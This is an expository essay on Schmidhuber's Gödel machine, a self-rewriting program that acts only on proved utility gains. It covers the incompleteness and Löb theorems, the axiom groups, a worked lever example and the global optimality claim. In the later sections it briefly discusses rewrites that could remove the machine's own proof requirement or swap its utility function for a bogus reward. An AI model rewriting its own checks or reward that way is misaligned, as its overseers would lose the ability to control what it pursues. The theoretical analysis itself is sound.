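# Specifying the Gödel machine's utility function inside its formal axiom system

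## How a Gödel machine works and the logic it depends on

A Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a computer program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, proposed the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and revised the paper until 2006. The program's utility function u defines "useful". It is a formula that assigns a number to the state of the machine and its environment, typically the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life. The program also contains an axiom system A, a set of formal assumptions about its hardware, initial software, environment and u, and all its proofs start from these assumptions. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves and used them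 to establish limits on what formal systems can prove.

Schmidhuber claims that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning roughly that waiting for a better one would not have been worthwhile. He holds that A can accommodate any goal that someone can formalise. It is less clear that designers can express the goal they intend in axioms, for an environment they only partly know. It is also unclear whether a machine that reasons in A can prove what it needs to, because a rewritten machine may go on acting on proofs, and Gödel's results restrict what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Schmidhuber accepts these restrictions but thinks them harmless, arguing that people are hardly better placed than the machine when a rewrite has no proof of usefulness.

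### One run of the machine

The machine runs in discrete time steps, from step 1 to a last step T. At step 1 its storage holds the initial software, which has two parts that run side by side. One part is an ordinary problem solver, which reads inputs and produces outputs and can use any existing learning method, however poor. The other part is the proof searcher, which generates proofs from the axiom system A and looks for useful rewrites of the software.

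The searcher looks for a candidate program, called switchprog, that would carry out a rewrite, and a proof that running it is worthwhile. To find them, it runs proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs. A short technique can produce a long proof, whereas going through all proofs in order of length would take time exponential in the length of the proof. Every technique has a prior probability P, which shrinks with its length. In phase i of the search, the searcher runs each technique whose P is at least 1/2^i for at most P × 2^i steps, and then clears the scratch storage. Suppose, for illustration, that techniques are strings over two possible instructions. A technique of three instructions then has P = 1/8 and gets at most 128 steps in phase 10, while a technique of ten instructions gets at most one.

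Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest suitable technique would need by itself. But the constant is on the order of 1/P, which is about a trillion for a forty-instruction technique in the constructed case. This slowness is one reason to let the machine rewrite its searcher too.

A technique builds its proof with a small fixed set of instructions. It can append an axiom, apply a rule of inference to two earlier theorems, delete a theorem to free storage, or copy a piece of code into switchprog. It can also record the current contents of part of storage as a theorem, so that a proof can use observations without deriving them from the initial state. A technique can add to the proof only through these instructions, so it cannot introduce invalid steps, and verification is trivial.

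The remaining instruction, check(), tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of the target theorem, which is that running switchprog at a given time yields more utility than not running it. If the line matches and the given time has not yet come, check() changes a bit called switchbit from 0 to 1, waits for the clock to pass that time, and transfers control to switchprog. Nothing else in the initial software can start switchprog. Once switchprog runs, it may overwrite all of the software, including the problem solver, the axioms and the proof searcher, but it cannot overwrite storage that the hardware reserves for itself, such as the clock.

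In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the searcher is eliminated during the run. The initial problem solver is Marcus Hutter's time-bounded version of AIXI, his ideal reward maximiser. AIXI predicts with a weighted mixture of possible environments and picks the action with the highest predicted reward, which in general requires unlimited computation. The time-bounded version begins with a very long set-up phase that yields no reward, while the environment repeatedly rewards pressing a lever.

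In this invented example, the machine lives for 10,000 steps, each lever press takes 10 steps and earns 1 unit of reward, and the set-up phase lasts until step 6,000. At step 1,900, a proof technique completes a proof about a switchprog that would start at step 2,000 and only press the lever. With 100 steps to spare, check() sets switchbit, waits, and hands control to the switchprog. About 8,000 steps remain, enough for about 800 presses. Without the switch, the initial solver could have collected at most 400 units.

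The proof must show that switching yields more utility than the default branch, in which the machine doesn't switch but keeps running and searching. That branch can yield more than those 400 units because it includes any later rewrites. A rewrite at step 3,000, for example, would still leave room for 700 presses. The comparison is easy in this environment because every ten steps of delay loses a press, and the proof needs only the further premise that finding and checking another rewrite takes at least ten steps. It has to establish which branch has the higher utility, but not the exact utility of either.

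Most rewrites would be less drastic. Schmidhuber expects the machine will often keep its searcher and change only the order in which it generates proofs, or how it divides its time between searching and acting. It might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worthwhile if the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime.

A Gödel machine cannot compute anything that an ordinary computer cannot. In a lecture reproduced in Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber says that any traditional computer becomes a Gödel machine when loaded with the right self-referential software, and that the limits Gödel found apply to it in full. Even with unlimited computing time, the machine never makes a rewrite that would raise utility if A contains no proof that the rewrite is useful. How much the design can do therefore depends on what formal theories can prove.

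### Theories, proofs and truth

A formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. The axioms are statements assumed without proof. There may be infinitely many, as long as a mechanical procedure can tell whether a given statement is one of them. A rule of inference lets one derive a new statement from earlier ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, leads from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q". A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A statement is provable in the theory, or the theory proves it, if some proof ends with that statement.

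Checking a proposed proof is mechanical, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that for any consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, no procedure can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. A Gödel machine therefore has to search for proofs. The standard example of such a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. The axiom system A also contains arithmetic, alongside its axioms about storage and rewards, so results about theories like PA carry over to it.

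A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Every statement follows from such a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves everything, including "0 = 1". Inconsistency would ruin a Gödel machine, because every candidate rewrite would have a proof that it is useful.

A theory is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound theory is consistent, but some consistent theories are unsound. Suppose A contains the axiom that the lever yields 2 units per press, while the real lever yields 1. A is unsound because the axiom is false, but it may still be consistent, at least until the machine records what a press actually yielded as a theorem.

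Gödel showed how to write statements about provability in the language of arithmetic. Every statement and every proof is given a code number. Whether the number n codes a proof of the statement with code m can then be calculated, and a formula of arithmetic can express it. For a theory T, let Prov(P) abbreviate the formula "some number codes a proof of P in T", and let Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, abbreviate "not Prov(0 = 1)". Prov(P) is a different statement from P, because it is about whether a proof of P exists, while P may be about primes or levers.

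A universal statement, which logicians call Π1, claims that every natural number has some mechanically checkable property. One example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which Schmidhuber uses as a sample task for his machine. A computer can check any given even number by trying all the pairs of smaller primes. The twin prime conjecture, that beyond every number lies a pair of primes differing by 2, does not have this form. A computer can search for a pair beyond a given number, but if it hasn't found one yet, it can't conclude that none exists.

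If a universal statement is false, it has a counterexample, and even a very weak theory of arithmetic can confirm the counterexample by calculation. So if a consistent theory contains basic arithmetic, every universal statement it proves is true, even if the theory is not sound. Con(T) is itself a universal statement, since it amounts to "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T".

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

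Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns any formal theory T that contains enough elementary arithmetic. If T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

The argument uses a statement G that Gödel constructed so that T proves "G if and only if not Prov(G)". Suppose T proved G. Then T would also prove Prov(G), because it can verify the code of the proof, and from Prov(G) it would derive the negation of G. So a consistent T does not prove G. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out in T, so T proves "if Con(T), then not Prov(G)", and hence "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, so a consistent T cannot prove Con(T).

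The theorem does not rule out proving consistency by other means. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA using a principle of induction that goes beyond PA. A consistency proof inside T would have provided little reassurance anyway. As the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency, since it proves everything.

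An exercise in the same book shows that even a theory of pure arithmetic can be consistent without being sound. The theory is PA with the negation of Con(PA) added as an axiom. If PA is consistent, so is this larger theory, because deriving a contradiction from the new axiom would amount to proving Con(PA) in PA, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. But the new axiom is false, since it states that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and no number does.

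People who trust a theory T normally believe, for each statement P, that if T proves P, then P is true. The scheme "if Prov(P), then P", with one instance for every P, is a reflection principle. Löb's theorem shows that a strong, consistent theory does not prove every instance, because if T proves "if Prov(P), then P", then T already proves P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about statements that are provably equivalent to their own provability, and that Martin Löb answered three years later with this more general result.

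A mathematician who trusts PA will accept that if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true. But PA can prove this conditional only if it proves the conjecture itself. A Gödel machine would need conditionals of this kind if it had to justify a rewrite on the grounds that everything A proves is true.

The LessWrong post *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* sketches how to derive Löb's theorem from the second incompleteness theorem in a few lines. Suppose that T proves "if Prov(P), then P". The proof adds the negation of P to T.

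1. By contraposition, T proves "if not P, then not Prov(P)".
2. Let T′ be the theory T with "not P" as an additional axiom. T′ then proves "not Prov(P)", the statement that T does not prove P.
3. That T does not prove P amounts to the consistency of T′. A contradiction in T′ would give a proof of P in T by reductio, and a proof of P in T would contradict the new axiom of T′. Both conversions are mechanical, so T′ can verify the equivalence, and T′ therefore proves Con(T′).
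4. By the second incompleteness theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So T′ is inconsistent.
5. Since adding "not P" to T produces a contradiction, T proves P.

Step 3 is the most important step because it turns a statement about what T does not prove into a statement about the consistency of a different theory, to which the second theorem then applies.

Conversely, the second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem, as Georg Kreisel observed. Let P be "0 = 1". T proves that 0 is not equal to 1, so within T the conditional "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "not Prov(0 = 1)", which is Con(T). If T proved Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

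## Schmidhuber's case that any formalisable goal can be written as axioms

Schmidhuber argues mostly by construction. He describes the machine and its surroundings in mathematical notation, writes a typical goal as an equation, and sorts the axioms a designer would need into six groups, with sample formulas for most of them. This material appears in the 2006 revision of *Gödel Machines* and, almost unchanged, in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009). He does not write out a complete axiom system, because he considers most of it textbook material. Readers can see that each kind of statement has a formal counterpart, but they must work out whether the sample axioms are enough to prove anything about utility.

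### The state, the environment and equation (1)

At time step t, the machine's entire storage is a single string of bits, s(t), which holds the software, the latest input, the output, the clock and whatever proof the searcher is working on. Parts of the string are written as ranges, so s7:9(t) means bits 7 to 9 at step t. Env(t) is the state of everything outside the machine. It need not be a string of bits, and the designers may know only part of it.

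A fixed function F, built into the hardware, determines the machine's next state s from its current state and the environment's state Env. For a Turing machine, F is its look-up table of moves. For an ordinary processor, s covers the storage, the registers and the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction. The environment changes in the same step, perhaps by chance, in response to the machine's output, or both.

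The typical goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the rest of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = Eμ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]  (1)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, which arrives as an input and is therefore part of s(t). The variable time is the current step, which can be read off the clock in s. The designers may or may not know the last step T in advance. Eμ[… | s, Env] is the expected value of the sum given the present states, the average over all possible futures weighted by their probabilities under a distribution μ. The axioms may specify μ in detail or hardly at all. If three steps remain, counting the present one, and each brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, then u is 2.4.

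The formula includes Env, which the machine cannot read directly. This is not a problem, because a proof only has to show that one value of u exceeds another for every Env the axioms allow. The rewards, however, are bits inside the machine, and whether they stand for what the designers wanted is a separate question.

The sum starts at the present step, so reward already collected does not count. It ends at T, which lies inside the expectation, so the utility includes any reward that a rewrite is expected to gain by prolonging the machine's life. In an earlier version of the paper, from December 2003, the sum runs only to the expected lifetime. Suppose a machine lives for either 100 or 300 steps with equal probability, and earns 1 unit per step from step 201 on. Its expected lifetime is 200 steps, so at step 1 the earlier formula gives a utility of 0. The later formula gives 50, because the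 machine has an even chance of earning 100 units. Both formulas are precise, but a machine built with the earlier one would give no weight to reward after step 200.

### What "formalisable" admits

Equation (1) is only an example. Schmidhuber also allows utility functions that favour the worst case over the expected case, or a higher reward per interval of time. The choice of utility function can reverse the ranking of two rewrites. Suppose one rewrite leads to 900 or 100 units of reward with equal probability, and another leads to 400 for certain. The first has the higher expected reward, 500 units, but the second is better in the worst case. Or suppose one rewrite lets the machine run for 1,000 steps and collect 500 units, while another lets it run for 600 steps and collect 420. The first gives the larger total, but the second gives more reward per step, 0.7 units against 0.5.

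Informal descriptions of the goal can switch between different objectives. In the lecture that Serious Science reproduces, Schmidhuber describes a useful rewrite as one that brings more reward per unit of time, and shortly afterwards gives the objective as expected reward over a limited lifetime. The descriptions agree as long as no rewrite changes how long the machine lives. If a rewrite can change that, the designers have to choose one of them to write the axiom.

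Traditional computing problems fit the same framework. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine receives a network of nodes joined by edges of various lengths. It has until time T to find a short closed path through all the nodes. The only reward comes at T and equals 1 divided by the length of the best path found so far, or 0 if the machine has found none. In another example, the machine must prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture quickly, and the reward is 1/t, where t is the time needed to produce and verify the first proof. A less tidy example is a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots in partly unknown terrain. It dies when its tank is empty, when it falls off a cliff, or after 100 years, and its reward is proportional to its lifetime.

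A utility function does not have to be computable. Schmidhuber points out that physicists use finite strings of symbols in their textbooks to reason about real numbers, most of which no program can compute. A finite proof can likewise show that one strategy is better than another in an environment that no computer could simulate.

The general claim is nearly true by definition, because a goal is formalisable if someone can express it in a formal language, and the designers can choose that language for A. But expressing a goal is easier than proving anything about it. For example, a constructed goal could give 10 units for pressing a green button if Goldbach's conjecture is true and 0 if it is false, and 1 unit for leaving the button alone. The axioms in A can express this goal exactly, but a proof that a rewrite which presses the button is useful would also prove Goldbach's conjecture, which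 remains unproven. Schmidhuber concedes that for some pathological utility functions and environments the machine will never prove a target theorem. He has to show that A can describe everything else that a proof about utility needs, including the machine itself.

### The six groups of axioms

Hardware axioms state how the storage changes from one step to the next, leaving aside inputs from outside. The sample formula concerns a processor that keeps its instruction pointer in the first 64 bits:

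for all t and n, if 0 < n < 2^64 − 1 and 1 < t < T and string2num(s1:64(t)) = n and s65(t) = '0', then string2num(s1:64(t + 1)) = n + 1

The function string2num converts a string of bits to a number, so the axiom states that the pointer increases by 1 at each step unless it would overflow or bit 65 signals a jump to another address. Further axioms would have to cover the jump and the overflow. Even a formula this simple is easy to get wrong. Schmidhuber's 2005 conference paper *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* describes the pointer as increasing by 64, but the formula underneath adds 1. The wording is left over from the 2003 version, where the formula also added 64. The slip is harmless in a paper, but the same error in a Gödel machine would make A unsound.

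Reward axioms give the cost of each hardware instruction and of outputs such as the movements of a robot. They also assign values to certain inputs, such as a punishment when the robot bumps into an obstacle, and define how the rewards and costs of a whole life combine into one number. For the sample formula, Schmidhuber assumes that only inputs from outside can change bits 17 and 18:

for all t1 and t2, if 1 ≤ t1 < t2 ≤ T and s17:18(t2) = '11', then R(t1, t2) = R(t1, t2 − 1) + 3

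R(t1, t2) is the cumulative reward between t1 and t2. Whenever the two bits are '11', the total rises by 3.

Environment axioms restrict how inputs may depend on earlier outputs. A weak axiom can be that the inputs come from an unknown distribution that a program could compute. A stronger one is that the environment is an unknown deterministic program drawn from the Speed Prior, a distribution that Schmidhuber designed to make hard-to-compute environments improbable. Designers may also assume that the current input always identifies the state of the environment, or that the environment is completely predictable. In the 2005 paper, Schmidhuber argues that all such assumptions must be formalisable because otherwise nobody could write scientific papers about them. That is a fair argument for assumptions that researchers have already put into mathematical form, but formalising an assumption does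 not show that a given environment satisfies it.

The axioms on uncertainty and strings are standard ones for arithmetic, calculus, probability, statistics and the manipulation of strings. They connect the other groups, so that proofs can derive bounds on expected rewards or on the remaining lifetime. Schmidhuber's sample here is a theorem that such axioms might yield:

for all t1, if t1 ≥ 1 and t1 + 15597 < T and s5:9(t1) = '01011' and x40:44(t1) = '00000', then there is a t with t1 < t < t1 + 15597 and Pμ( x17:22(t) = '011011' | s(t1) ) > 998/1000

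The variable x holds the input. So if certain bits of storage and input have the stated values, there is a step among roughly the next 15,600 at which a particular six-bit input will arrive with probability above 99.8%. The theorem is stronger than the claim that the input will probably arrive at some point in that period, because it concerns the probability at one particular step.

Initial state axioms describe the storage at step 1, for example s7:9(1) = '010'. They can omit parts of it, because many theorems about the machine's behaviour do not depend on every bit. The last group, the utility axioms, defines u, for example with equation (1).

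### How the software can describe itself

The initial state axioms seem circular because they describe the storage at step 1, which contains the axioms themselves. If the software held a literal list of all its own bits, the list would have to include its own bits. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a finite string cannot contain a complete copy of itself as a proper part, since the part is shorter than the whole.

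Schmidhuber's answer is that some programs can print their own text. Programmers call such a program a quine, and English instructions can work the same way:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes exactly the line above. The quoted part describes only the words before it, and the reader gets the rest by applying a rule to the quotation.

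Zhang and colleagues lay out a self-describing program in the same way, as a description followed by a body. The body is the working part of the program and includes a routine that decodes the description. Suppose the body has 1,000 bits and the description is a plain copy of them, making the program 2,000 bits long. To find bit 1,300 of the program at step 1, the routine looks up bit 300 of the description. It looks in the same place to find bit 300 of the program, because the first 1,000 bits are the description itself. The routine therefore needs only 1,000 stored bits and a short rule to produce all 2,000. A Gödel machine's instruction for fetching axioms can use such a routine to produce any axiom of the form sm:n(1) = z when a proof needs it, without storing a list of these axioms.

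Programs can do more with their own text than print it. Kleene's recursion theorem, which Zhang and colleagues use as their foundation, covers any computable transformation that turns every program text into a program text. For each such transformation, some program behaves exactly as its own transformed text would. The theorem yields a quine if the transformation turns each text into a program that prints that text, and a program that searches for proofs about itself if the transformation produces a program that searches for proofs about the text. The theorem is standard and does not depend on the more speculative parts of their preprint, which concern language models.

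The description also stays true after the machine has rewritten itself, because an initial state axiom describes only what the storage contained at step 1. To reason about the present, a proof has to use the hardware axioms to follow the changes since step 1, or use a newer observation.

Circularity is therefore not an obstacle, though a working implementation takes considerable effort. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink describes an attempt to build a Gödel machine. He considers one technical problem solved, namely how a system can inspect and safely modify its own running code at any time. The team was encoding the system's operational semantics, the rules for what each instruction does, within a program that the system itself runs. This encoding, the counterpart of the hardware axioms, was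 still unfinished ten years after the first paper.

### Turning observations into theorems

Initial state axioms cannot contain what the machine learns during its life, so an instruction called state2theorem records storage contents as theorems. Given two positions m and n, it reads the bits between them and adds a theorem such as s6:9(7775555) = '1001' to the current proof, labelled with the time of the reading. This is a short cut for the machine's own computations, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out its result, but the machine can learn inputs from an unpredictable environment only by observing them.

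The time label keeps the theorems consistent with one another, even if bits 6 to 9 are '1001' at step 7,775,555 and '0110' a moment later. A conflict could arise if the bits changed while they were being read, because the theorem might then describe a state that never existed. The instruction pointer, for example, changes many times while the reading routine runs. The routine's own position, which it keeps in storage, also changes as it reads. state2theorem therefore first checks whether the rest of its own code could change the requested part, and does nothing if so.

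Schmidhuber suggests two ways round this restriction. The hardware could save fast-changing values at regular intervals in a reserved area, where the machine can read slightly outdated copies. A proof could also deduce a value the machine cannot observe, for instance by analysing the code to work out where the pointer must have been. Some values may remain inaccessible to both methods, a limit he compares to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

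Each of these theorems describes a single moment. If the machine has pressed a lever a thousand times and received a reward each time, state2theorem can record those thousand facts, but they do not logically imply that the next press will bring a reward. That inference needs an environment axiom, for example one stating that the lever's behaviour never changes, or that it changes with a probability below some bound.

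### The target theorem

Schmidhuber's target theorem compares two versions of the machine's state at a time t1. Let On be the state s(t1) with switchbit set to 1, whatever the bit's real value is, and let Off be the same state with switchbit set to 0. The theorem then reads:

u(On, Env(t1)) > u(Off, Env(t1))  (2)

On the left side of the formula, switchprog takes over, and on the right side the machine continues on the default branch. Target theorems differ only in the number t1. Switchprog doesn't appear in the formula by name because it is part of s(t1).

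A comparison that relied on the real value of switchbit could be badly wrong. In a deterministic machine, its value at t1 is already settled, so one of the two situations never occurs. Suppose the searcher looked instead for two ordinary conditionals, "if switchbit(t1) = 1, the machine earns 900" and "if switchbit(t1) = 0, it earns 100". In standard logic, a conditional with a false first part is true regardless of its second part. If switchbit(t1) is 1, the second conditional is true even if the default branch would have earned 5,000. Formula (2) avoids this problem because u is a function of states and has a value even for a state the machine never enters.

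The hardware axioms must cover both branches. The sample axiom about the instruction pointer describes only s(t), the sequence of states the machine actually goes through. Zhang and colleagues define the hardware axioms as a specification of the transition function F, which covers every combination of machine state and environment state. These axioms let a proof follow the machine forward from both sides of (2).

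Because t1 comes after the proof is complete, the proof has to predict part of the state at t1. In one approach Schmidhuber sketches, the proof first establishes that at t1 switchprog will contain a certain string, that the software p will still be the initial software, and any other relevant facts. This prediction does not specify the value of switchbit. The proof then shows that if the prediction holds, so does (2), and the target theorem follows by modus ponens.

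### What the sample reward axiom leaves out

To prove (2), it is enough to find a number that the left side must reach and the right side cannot reach. This means proving a lower bound for switching and an upper bound for the default branch. The sample reward axiom provides neither. It specifies that R rises by 3 when bits 17 and 18 are '11', but not what happens when they are '00', '01' or '10'. A proof can use only the axioms, so it cannot assume, as a reader naturally would, that reward stays the same in those cases.

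The sample axiom can't be used to prove that a life of 1,000 steps brings at most 3,000 units. A proof can establish only what is true in every world where the axioms hold, and the sample axiom would still hold in a world where '11' gives 3 units and '00' gives 100, which would make the claim false. The same reasoning shows that no other upper bound can be proved. Nor can any lower bound, since the axiom also allows worlds where '00' subtracts units, such as 100 each time.

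The axiom also doesn't define the sum's starting value. It applies only if t1 is smaller than t2, so it never gives a value for R(t1, t1), the reward of a single step. This matters somewhat less when comparing two branches, because an unknown starting value cancels out if it is the same on both, but the axioms would have to state that it is.

Two closing axioms repair this:

for all t1 and t2, if 1 ≤ t1 < t2 ≤ T and s17:18(t2) is not '11', then R(t1, t2) = R(t1, t2 − 1)

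for all t from 1 to T, R(t, t) = 3 if s17:18(t) = '11', and R(t, t) = 0 otherwise

By induction on t2, R(t1, t2) is at most 3 times the number of steps from t1 to t2, inclusive, which gives the ceiling of 3,000 units for 1,000 steps. A must also include the definition r(t) = R(t, t) to connect R with equation (1).

In the December 2003 version, the sample formula is instead R(t1, t2) = r(t1) + R(t1 + 1, t2) whenever t1 < t2. This shows how rewards add up, but it does not specify r or give a value for R(t2, t2), where the recursion ends.

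None of this refutes Schmidhuber, who presents the formula as an example and mentions further axioms that define the value of the machine's whole life. But it shows that he leaves the designer to state that only the listed events bring reward, which people describing a goal tend to take for granted. AI researchers call the general difficulty the frame problem, meaning that a formal description of change also has to state what stays the same.

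### A complete example with a lever

This example machine is invented, and its numbers are far too small for a real proof search. It runs for T = 1,000 steps and can get 1 unit of reward per step by pressing a lever. Its initial problem solver does not press the lever before step 401. The searcher has found a switchprog that erases the rest of the software and then presses the lever at every step. The switch is proposed for step t1 = 50, and loading the new program takes ten steps.

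If switchbit is 0 at step 50, the initial software discards the current proof and switchprog, then clears its storage until step 80 before testing anything else. A later switchprog also needs ten steps to load, so it cannot start pressing before step 91.

The proof uses these axioms:

| Group | Axiom | Purpose in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The clock advances by 1 per step, and life ends after step 1,000 in every run. | Gives both branches the same T |
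| Hardware | From any state, each instruction changes the storage as F prescribes. | Allows the proof to follow the code on both branches |
| Hardware | Loading any switchprog takes ten steps, without output. | Fixes the cost of a switch |
| Hardware | The machine presses at most once per step, and only if the running program contains the order. | Limits the number of presses |
| Reward | If the lever input is '1' at a step, r is 1. | Gives the lower bound for switching |
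| Reward | If the lever input is '0' at a step, r is 0. | Closing axiom, gives the upper bound for the default branch |
| Environment | If the machine presses at a step, the lever input is '1' at that step. | Connects presses with reward |
| Environment | If it does not press, the lever input is '0'. | Closing axiom, excludes reward without a press |
| Uncertainty and strings | The standard axioms of arithmetic, with finite sums and induction | Adds up the rewards |
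| Uncertainty and strings | If a quantity is at least c in every possible future, so is its expected value, and likewise for "at most". | Leads from certain bounds to bounds on u |
| Uncertainty and strings | Replacing switchbit in a state changes no other bit. | Makes the two sides of (2) comparable |
| Initial state | The bits of the solver, the searcher and check() at step 1 | Supplies the code that the proof follows |
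| Utility | Equation (1) | Defines u |

The proof also uses one theorem from state2theorem, which states that switchprog contained the pressing program at step 40. From the code and the hardware axioms, the proof derives that nothing overwrites switchprog between steps 40 and 50, and that the initial software is still intact at step 50. Schmidhuber's sketch requires this prediction.

If the machine switches (switchbit = 1), it loads switchprog during steps 51 to 60 and presses at every step from 61 to 1,000, a total of 940 presses. Each press brings 1 unit under the environment and reward axioms, so the sum in equation (1) is 940 in every possible future, and u on the left side of (2) is 940.

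On the default branch, only the initial solver or a program installed by a later switch can press. The initial solver's code contains no press before step 401, the searcher never presses, and only check() can start a switchprog. Since a later switchprog cannot press before step 91, the machine does not press from step 50 to step 90. From step 91 to step 1,000 it presses at most once per step, so at most 910 times in all. Under the closing axioms, steps without a press add nothing to u. So u on the right side is at most 910, which is less than 940, and target theorem (2) follows.

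The bound of 910 holds for any program the searcher might find on the default branch, even one that presses perfectly from step 91 on. The initial solver could earn at most 600 units if the machine found no further rewrite, but comparing against 600 would ignore the later rewrites that belong to the default branch. The theorem would still follow if a later program could press from step 62, since the default branch could then earn at most 939 units. With step 61 the bound would be 940, and the strict inequality would no longer follow from these premises.

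Without the closing axiom for reward, the other axioms allow a world where every step without a press brings 5 units. Switching would then yield 55 units for the 11 idle steps from 50 to 60 and 940 for the presses, 995 in total. The default branch would yield 205 units for the 41 idle steps from 50 to 90 and at least 1 unit for each of the remaining 910 steps, so at least 1,115. The target theorem is false in that world, so the remaining axioms cannot prove it. The axiom that fixes the lifetime is just as necessary. If switching could shorten the machine's life by 30 steps, its guaranteed reward would fall to 910 units and it would lose its lead over the default branch.

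Upper bounds are harder to prove in a richer environment. Suppose the axioms leave open whether the machine could press a second lever that pays 2 units per step instead of the first. The best provable upper bound for the default branch is then 1,820 units, and the proof fails even if no such lever exists. To make the theorem provable again, the designers would need an axiom that excludes the second lever or limits how soon any program could find it.

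## Schmidhuber's case that a proved rewrite is globally optimal

A target theorem mentions only one candidate program. Schmidhuber raises the worry that a machine acting on such a theorem could therefore take the first improvement it finds and miss a better one that a little more searching would have turned up. He answers it with his Theorem 4.1, which he calls the Global Optimality Theorem.

### Theorem 4.1 and its proof

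The theorem assumes that the utility function u is formalisable and that the axiom system A is consistent. It states that any rewrite the machine carries out by running a switchprog after proving target theorem (2) is globally optimal, meaning that starting the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one later.

The proof is short:

1. At time t1 the machine has two options. It can run the present switchprog (switchbit = 1), or it can keep its present software, which goes on searching for proofs and switchprogs (switchbit = 0).
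2. The utility of the second option depends on everything that happens afterwards. It therefore takes account of all the switchprogs, possibly infinitely many, that the searcher might consider later.
3. Suppose that waiting would yield at least as much as switching. Then (2) would be false, and a consistent A would not prove it.
4. But the searcher has proved (2), so waiting yields less.

Steps 1 and 2 only spell out what (2) means, but a hypothetical example shows why they answer the objection that the machine is greedy. Suppose the initial problem solver would earn 300 units in the time left. The searcher has found a program X, which would earn 500 units but contains no searcher. If it kept searching, it would find a better program Y, and the default branch would earn 800 units in total. A greedy machine compares 500 with 300 and installs X. But the right side of (2) is 800, so (2) is false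 for X. The machine needs no information about Y to avoid the mistake, because a proof in favour of X would have to show that the default branch earns less than 500 units, and true axioms do not imply that.

The left side of (2) also covers the rest of the machine's life. If X kept the searcher running, the machine could use X now and still switch to Y later, perhaps for a total of 830 units. Target theorem (2) would then be true for X.

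### The relaxed target theorem

Schmidhuber also offers a weaker condition for switching. With On and Off again standing for the state at t1 with switchbit set to 1 and to 0, it reads:

u(On, Env(t1)) ≥ u(Off, Env(t1))  (3)

A machine that uses (3) changes itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse. Theorem 4.1 then holds with "at least as high as" in place of "higher than". The difference matters when a proof yields only a tie. For example, in the variant of the lever example where a later program could start pressing at step 61, the premises imply (3) but not (2).

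Schmidhuber uses (3) in an example about an agent whose goal includes avoiding hunger. It is 8 pm, the fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to work out every detail of the best trip, but it can prove that it should change its plans at least enough to set off now. The rewrite leaves the route and the next day's plans open, so the agent can still improve them later.

The weaker condition also allows rewrites that achieve nothing. When losing a few steps does not reduce reward, a switchprog that merely resets switchbit and returns control to the old software can satisfy (3).

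### Later changes and the collapse of meta-levels

A switchprog may overwrite the proof searcher, and with it the rule that every rewrite needs a proof. Readers therefore asked Schmidhuber what prevents later changes from being destructive. He replied that the machine makes the first change only if that change is provably useful for all the future changes it enables. In the 2009 version of the paper, Schmidhuber moved this reply to directly after the proof of Theorem 4.1.

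A learning program can contain a procedure that improves how it learns, another that improves that procedure, and so on through any number of "meta-levels". In most such designs, people fix the topmost procedure by hand. Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine collapses all the meta-levels into one, because any proof of a target theorem automatically shows that the rewrite is good for all later self-modifications it affects.

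This is right about the total. If a switchprog installed software that later shut the machine down at step 400, the left side of (2) would include no reward after step 400. But (2) does not show that each later change will be an improvement. Suppose that after a switch the machine earns 1,000 units with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 a later change ruins it before it earns anything. The expected utility of switching is 900 units, so if waiting would bring 600 for certain, (2) is true and the machine may take the risk. If u were the worst-case reward instead, switching would be worth 0 and the machine would have to wait. The amount of protection the theorem gives against destructive changes therefore depends on u.

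The proof must also predict the later changes well enough to evaluate them. If the new software keeps making rewrites that it has proved useful in A, the obvious way to show that those rewrites will be useful is to argue that whatever A proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents A from proving this in general.

Schmidhuber also addresses the worry that the machine could switch to a program that replaces u with a bogus function assigning huge rewards for nothing. He answers that the switch must be justified under the present u. If the new software pursued the invented rewards and stopped pressing the lever, the left side of (2) would include no reward from further presses, however large the rewards under the new function.

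### What "globally optimal" means

In Theorem 4.1, "globally optimal" means better than waiting. Schmidhuber's overview describes the present switchprog more strongly, as "the best of all possible relevant self-changes", but he weakens this claim considerably by adding that it is relative to the resource limits and the initial search strategy.

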